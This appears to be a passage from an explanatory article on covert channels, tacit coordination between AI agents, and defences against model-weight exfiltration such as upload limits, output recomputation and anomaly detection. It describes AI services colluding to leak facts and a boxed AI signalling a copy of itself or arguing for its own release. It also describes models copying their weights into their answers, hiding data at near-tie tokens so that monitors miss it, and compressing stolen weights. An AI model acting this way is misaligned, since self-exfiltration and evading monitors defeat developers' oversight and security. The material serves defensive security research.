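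Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on coordination without communication, using questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to match another player's choice, the models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to miss answers that stood out for cultural reasons, and did much better when the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group.

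More reasoning didn't help the agents coordinate, which is surprising if coordination depends on each agent thinking about the other. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. If two agents did this with records in different orders, the receiver would read a different fact from the one the sender meant.

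These results make tacit coordination plausible, but they don't show that it would work for a leak. The experiments tested whether models could match each other's answers to everyday questions, not whether they could find the most damaging fact in a file that only one of them could see.

An auditor might test for coordination by posing as the owner and watching whether the service starts to signal. Schroeder de Witt points out that this test fails once agents can verify each other's identity, because the service can then signal only to the real owner.

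### How little capacity is little enough

The condition about capacity is too weak as stated. Under it, half a bit of capacity would count as safe for the one-bit diagnosis in the 10,000-bit record. But an on-or-off signal with that capacity is misread only 11% of the time, so the owner would be right about the diagnosis 89% of the time.

Cutting the capacity by 97%, to 0.03 bits, reduces the owner's advantage over chance by only 80%. The owner is still right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt gives the safer version of the condition, which is that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

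Leaking rare facts takes even less capacity. Almost every answer about the disease the blackmailer is looking for is "no", so an efficient code can send the answers in about 0.011 bits per patient on average. If a hospital submits a million records in one job, the service can identify every patient with the disease in about 11,400 bits. That is little more than the 10,000 bits it would need to leak one complete record.

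A limit on capacity works much better for secrets that are useless unless most of the secret leaks. If ten bits of a 512-bit encryption key leak, a thief still has 2^502 possibilities to try. Schroeder de Witt accepts that the old reasoning often holds where the harm is spread over many bits, as when a thief needs most of a record to impersonate somebody.

### What earlier researchers had worked out

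Moskowitz and Kang showed in 1994 that a channel with zero capacity can still leak dangerous information. Their example sends one bit at a time without error, but each bit takes twice as long as the one before. The first takes 1 tick, the second 2, the third 4 and so on, so n bits take 2^n − 1 ticks. The average rate, n/(2^n − 1), falls towards zero as the message gets longer, and because capacity is a long-run rate, the channel's capacity is zero. Yet it delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks, and it would deliver a yes-or-no diagnosis, which needs only one bit, in the first tick.

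A proposed "small message criterion" limits short leaks according to the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to send, and how accurately it arrives. A hospital might require, for example, that nobody can send one bit in less than a day with more than 55% accuracy. The criterion doesn't distinguish a diagnosis from a shoe size, but if it is strict enough for one bit, it protects the diagnosis however cleverly the sender chooses what to send, because no single bit gets out quickly and reliably.

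Moskowitz and Kang expected the criterion to reduce performance, and thought designers should tighten it for more sensitive data. They also described a device they called the pump, which was meant to satisfy the criterion with little loss of performance. It passes messages from a less secret system to a more secret one and returns each acknowledgement after a partly random delay, so that the more secret system can't easily signal through the timing.

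Quantitative information flow, the field that produced gain functions, had gone further. The 2012 measure already covered an adversary who wants to guess one property of a secret, such as a diagnosis. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) measures a secret's vulnerability by how useful the attacker's knowledge of it is, and models attacker and defender as opposing players in a game.

Schroeder de Witt concedes most of this, crediting the game theorist Robert Aumann with showing in 1974 how small signals can coordinate players. Schroeder de Witt also acknowledges that researchers already knew the harm from a leak could be out of proportion to the amount of information leaked, but presents the application to confinement as new. In the earlier models, according to the note, the analyst fixes what each piece of information is worth, whereas strategic agents can pick the most damaging fact themselves.

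The difference is smaller than this suggests. Alvim and colleagues calculate the worst leakage over all gain functions within a given range, because a defender may not know what an adversary values, so their mathematics allows for an agent that picks its own target. The note's main contribution is to warn people who use Lampson's fallback that stating how many bits a channel can leak doesn't finish a safety argument. Somebody still has to work out what an adversary could do with those bits. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the note yet.

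### Making the bit less valuable

If a designer can't get the capacity low enough, they can instead reduce the harm the bit can do. Lampson's cautious customer gives a service only the data it needs, and a billing service may not need the diagnosis. Withholding the diagnosis is not always enough, since a list of treatments may reveal it. A law that stops insurers from using a diagnosis lowers its value to them, but not to a blackmailer.

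Schroeder de Witt favours this general approach and suggests changing the agents' incentives and controlling what they know in common, but admits that it is unclear what tools could control that shared knowledge. Schroeder de Witt also predicts that the problem will get worse as AI improves. Better monitoring helps defenders find channels and reduce their capacity, but this may not reduce the harm, and better agents make better use of the capacity that remains.

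Defenders can also use a capable model to identify which fact in a record would be most damaging, then remove or blur it before the record reaches the service. They would still be at a disadvantage, because they have to find every such fact and the agents need only one.

### A boxed AI with no accomplice

The argument doesn't carry over directly to a single boxed AI. If nobody outside can decode the AI's signals, it has no one to coordinate with, and under Schroeder de Witt's conditions, limiting what it leaks still limits the harm. The note makes a related distinction between Yampolskiy's work, which it describes as concerned with restricting one AI, and its own subject, agents that must coordinate.

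A boxed AI can do great harm with a one-bit answer, such as telling a hospital that an unsafe drug is safe. No secret has leaked, and the gain-function formula can't measure the damage. The formula applies to a receiver who knows how each output relates to the secret and responds optimally, so an extra message can never reduce the receiver's expected gain. This fits the owner of a dishonest service, who knows the code. The hospital, however, is mistaken about how the AI chose its answer, so the message harms it. The staff would need to know the AI's aims to measure that harm.

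The argument does apply if the AI has a partner outside, and a partner may be easier to find than it was in 1973. Another copy of the same model, working for a different customer, might not need to agree on a code beforehand. If the outside copy were deciding between two plans, the boxed copy could use one bit to tell it which to carry out. A laboratory that publishes a boxed model's answers, even if each is only a "yes" or "no", should therefore count every copy in use elsewhere as a possible receiver.

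## Model weights: where the covert-channel approach still works

A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are like an encryption key in that a thief gains little from a small part of them. But they are far larger than a key, running to trillions of bits, and a working copy requires nearly all of them. Developers guard the weights because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

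### A secret that takes years to leak

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. For a model of one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes:

at 1 megabyte per second, 10^12 / 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days

at 10 kilobytes per second, 10^12 / 10^4 = 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 years

At the lower speed, the developer has three years to notice the theft, and the model will probably be out of date before the thief has all of it.

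Because the weights file is so large, overlooking some channels is also less dangerous. The Orange Book counted 100 bits per second as a high rate for a covert channel. At that rate, a hidden radio signal would take about 2,500 years to send a terabyte. Defenders can miss many slow channels and still protect the weights, as long as they control the fast ones, such as network cables and removable disks.

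Defenders don't need to know a thief's aims to protect model weights, because they know which file must stay inside. A limit on how fast data can leave over the network cable works equally well against a hacker, a dishonest employee or a model trying to copy itself. If a model persuades an employee to help it, the limit still protects the weights unless the employee raises it or carries out a copy on a disk.

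In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers that run a model, so that even an attacker who completely controlled the servers couldn't get the weights out. He gave the limits about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

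The proposal works best if the weights are much larger than everything else that has to leave the data centre and if a fragment of them is nearly worthless, but neither condition always holds.

### Answers as large as the secret

Roy Rinberg's post *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, and that a leading model is also about a terabyte. A limit on outgoing data has to be high enough for that text to reach customers, so a thief who took over the whole connection could copy the model in a day. A limit of 10 kilobytes per second would let through less than a thousandth of the text.

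These figures are rough. A reader of the post used published traffic numbers to estimate 1 to 10 terabytes of text per data centre per day, and 1 to 10 terabytes for a model. Both estimates are higher, but the conclusion is much the same.

Another reader objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. A thief who wants to avoid notice can limit the transfer to the connection's spare capacity or hide the weights inside the answers. But a fast enough theft doesn't need to be secret, because it is over before anybody can respond. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. An outbound limit slows this kind of theft enough to give staff time to stop it.

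### What developers do

Anthropic began using outbound limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being caught.

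In its full report on ASL-3, Anthropic called these limits experimental. The company thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step towards that. The work had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems. Employees also need a second person's approval to access the weights, which makes it harder to get round the limits by copying the file onto a disk.

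Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still lists the outbound limits and says they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. But it says ASL-3 is not meant to stop nation-states with new methods of attack, or insiders who have regular access to the systems that process the weights. These descriptions don't give transfer speeds, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

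By August 2026, Anthropic had gone further. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have standing access to systems containing weights. Besides thieves breaking in, the company now worries about its own models hacking their way out.

OpenAI moved its most advanced training offline mainly to contain its models, but disconnecting a cluster also makes the weights on it harder to copy. Proposals for the most heavily protected data centres would use hardware to cap how fast data can leave, which would slow a theft even if nobody detected it and the thief controlled all the software.

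### Recomputing the answer

A limit on traffic can't stop a thief from hiding the weights in the model's answers. A language model usually has several plausible next tokens to choose from, and the server picks one partly at random. A compromised server can instead pick whichever plausible token encodes the next piece of the weights. The answer still makes sense, and an accomplice posing as a customer can decode it.

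But the server's random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, called a seed. Anybody who has the seed can reproduce them. In one common method, the model gives every possible token a score, the seed gives every token a random bonus, and the server sends the token with the highest total:

token sent = the token i with the largest value of l_i / T + g_i

Here l_i is the token's score and g_i is its bonus. T, the temperature, controls how much the bonuses matter. Suppose T is 1, "crack" scores 2.1 and "fracture" scores 1.4. If the seed gives them bonuses of 0.3 and 1.2, their totals are 2.4 and 2.6, so the server must send "fracture". A server that sends "crack" has broken the rule, even though "crack" was the more likely word.

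Rinberg and colleagues propose recording every prompt, answer and seed, and having a separate, trusted machine recompute a random sample of the answers. This is a modern form of masking, in which the server no longer controls what goes into the legitimate channel. The weights, prompt and seed allow only one answer, just as some signature schemes allow only one signature.

Checking an answer is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing it, because a server has to write one token at a time, while the checker already has the whole text and can process every position at once. The choice of answers to check has to be secret, or the thief will hide data in the others.

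The recomputation isn't exact, because computers round numbers. The result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which changes with the number of customers the server is handling. If two tokens have totals of 2.60001 and 2.60000, two honest machines may choose differently. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left about 2% of tokens undetermined. If the thief can choose between two tokens at each of those places, the answers carry

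0.02 × log2 2 = 0.02 bits per token

or about 10 bits in an answer of 500 tokens.

In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the check left a thief less than 0.5% of the information the text could otherwise carry. Theft would therefore take more than 200 times as long. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

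The developer has to trust the checking machine, much as Lampson's customer had to trust the supervisor. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody can tamper with the records and that the server has no side channel, such as the timing of its replies. The checking machine is easier to defend than the server because it doesn't have to be fast and can be almost entirely disconnected.

### Telling theft from rounding errors

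The check also wrongly flags some tokens. Rinberg and colleagues give the rate as under 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their introduction. At the lower rate, checking a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens at four characters each, would wrongly flag about 25 million tokens daily. Rinberg and colleagues let each developer decide how to combine the flags into an alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how much this decision matters. In four open models, 41% to 87% of honest answers had at least one token that didn't match the recomputed one. They tested an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous, meaning both unlikely given the seed and outside the model's top few choices. Within 250 answers, this alarm went off for almost all honest traffic. It never went off for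 a thief who didn't know the seed, because the thief always chose from the model's top few tokens.

Their own test gathers evidence over many answers. It counts an answer as suspicious if it has a mismatch at a place where the two highest totals were not close, since rounding is unlikely to explain that. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 for a suspicious answer and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers look suspicious, and λ sets how strongly the test reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. For honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If a thief's changes make 40% of answers suspicious, the evidence will typically reach 200 after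 about 19 answers.

The alarm sounds at 200. The full test averages seven versions with different definitions of "close". The chance that honest traffic will ever set off the alarm is at most 1%, provided the prompts and the software stay similar to those used to estimate q.

This test always caught the thief who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can change tokens only where there is nearly a tie, which makes each change look like a rounding error. On one model, the test caught such a thief every time at about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches are more common, it never caught one within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token.

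At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a terabyte would take about three years, even if the thief controlled every server and all 250 billion tokens a day. Stealing a 512-bit key would take about 17,000 tokens, or roughly 60 answers of the length used in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that rates like this "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets".

### What the model itself says

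Recomputation can detect when a server has changed the model's output, but not when the model's own output is harmful. If a boxed AI's answer contains a persuasive argument for its release, the trusted machine will recompute the same argument and approve it. The number lists written by a teacher model that prefers owls would pass too, because recomputation would produce the same lists.

Rinberg and colleagues say that their method offers no defence if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. If an AI agent has access to the weights file and copies numbers from it into its answers, the checker will produce the same numbers from the same input, so the comparison will not reveal the leak. The outbound limit still slows the leak because it restricts the amount of data, regardless of who wrote it.

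### Compression on both sides

All these times assume that the thief sends the weights at full size. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief could first shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100, which could cut the time from months to days. Ordinary compressed models have to run quickly, but a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to unpack. According to Promptfoo's *Aggressive Compression Model Theft*, the tests used models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, so the largest models might not shrink as well.

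Developers can use compression too, because text shrinks more easily than weights. If answers leave the secure area compressed and a machine outside unpacks them, the developer can set a tighter limit on outgoing data. A language model can compress text by predicting each token, since predictable tokens need few bits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), which Rinberg co-wrote and summarises in his post, reports that this method reduced chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size when the model had add-ons trained for particular subjects.

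The table gives the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model if the thief can use all the capacity that is left.

| Arrangement | Weights at full size | Shrunk 16 times | Shrunk 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terabyte of answers a day | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| The same answers, compressed to 9% | 11 days | 17 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Recomputation that leaves 0.5% of the capacity | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
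| A limit of 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days |

Against the best compression, only the last two arrangements give staff more than a few hours to respond. Brown and colleagues also suggest putting a forensic watermark in the weights, a hidden mark that helps the developer trace a stolen copy but doesn't prevent the theft.

A more drastic way to shrink the traffic is to send only hints. Rinberg and his co-authors had a small model, Claude Haiku, attempt a problem outside the secure area and then ask a larger one inside it, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions. Only the answers, ten bits in total, had to leave. The larger model could work out what the smaller one would ask, so the questions didn't have to be sent in either. The method closed between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. Rinberg says it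 isn't reliable enough to use yet. It also fails when the small model lacks a fact that it can't guess, such as the square root of 17 to six decimal places.

### When a part is enough

A fragment of a model is usually worthless because each answer depends on calculations that run through the whole network. But sometimes the valuable part is small, as when a company trains a private add-on for a model that anyone can download. A thief can download the model and needs to steal only the add-on, which is 10 to 200 megabytes according to Rinberg's post. A team of about 20 people might send out 0.7 gigabytes a day in ordinary use. At that rate, the add-on could leak in about 20 minutes to 7 hours, depending on its size.

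A developer can make stolen fragments less useful by changing the weights regularly, so that pieces taken in different months don't fit together. Simply reshuffling the network isn't enough, because a thief could probably undo it.

### Copying by imitation

A thief can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. This is an ordinary technique when the existing model's owner permits it, but a competitor can do it without permission by posing as a customer. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) lists illicit distillation as one of seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involved a model from Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

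An outbound limit can't prevent distillation, because the imitator needs only the answers that the service is meant to sell. Recomputation can't prevent it either, and even helps ensure that the imitator receives genuine answers. The copy may be worse than the original, but the imitator doesn't have to move a terabyte of weights.

*Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), an outside commentary on a later edition of the company's risk report, indicates that Anthropic now covers defences against distillation as well as the security of the weights. To stop distillation, a developer has to work out which customers are collecting answers to train a rival model, but those customers can spread their requests over many accounts, and each request may look like ordinary use.
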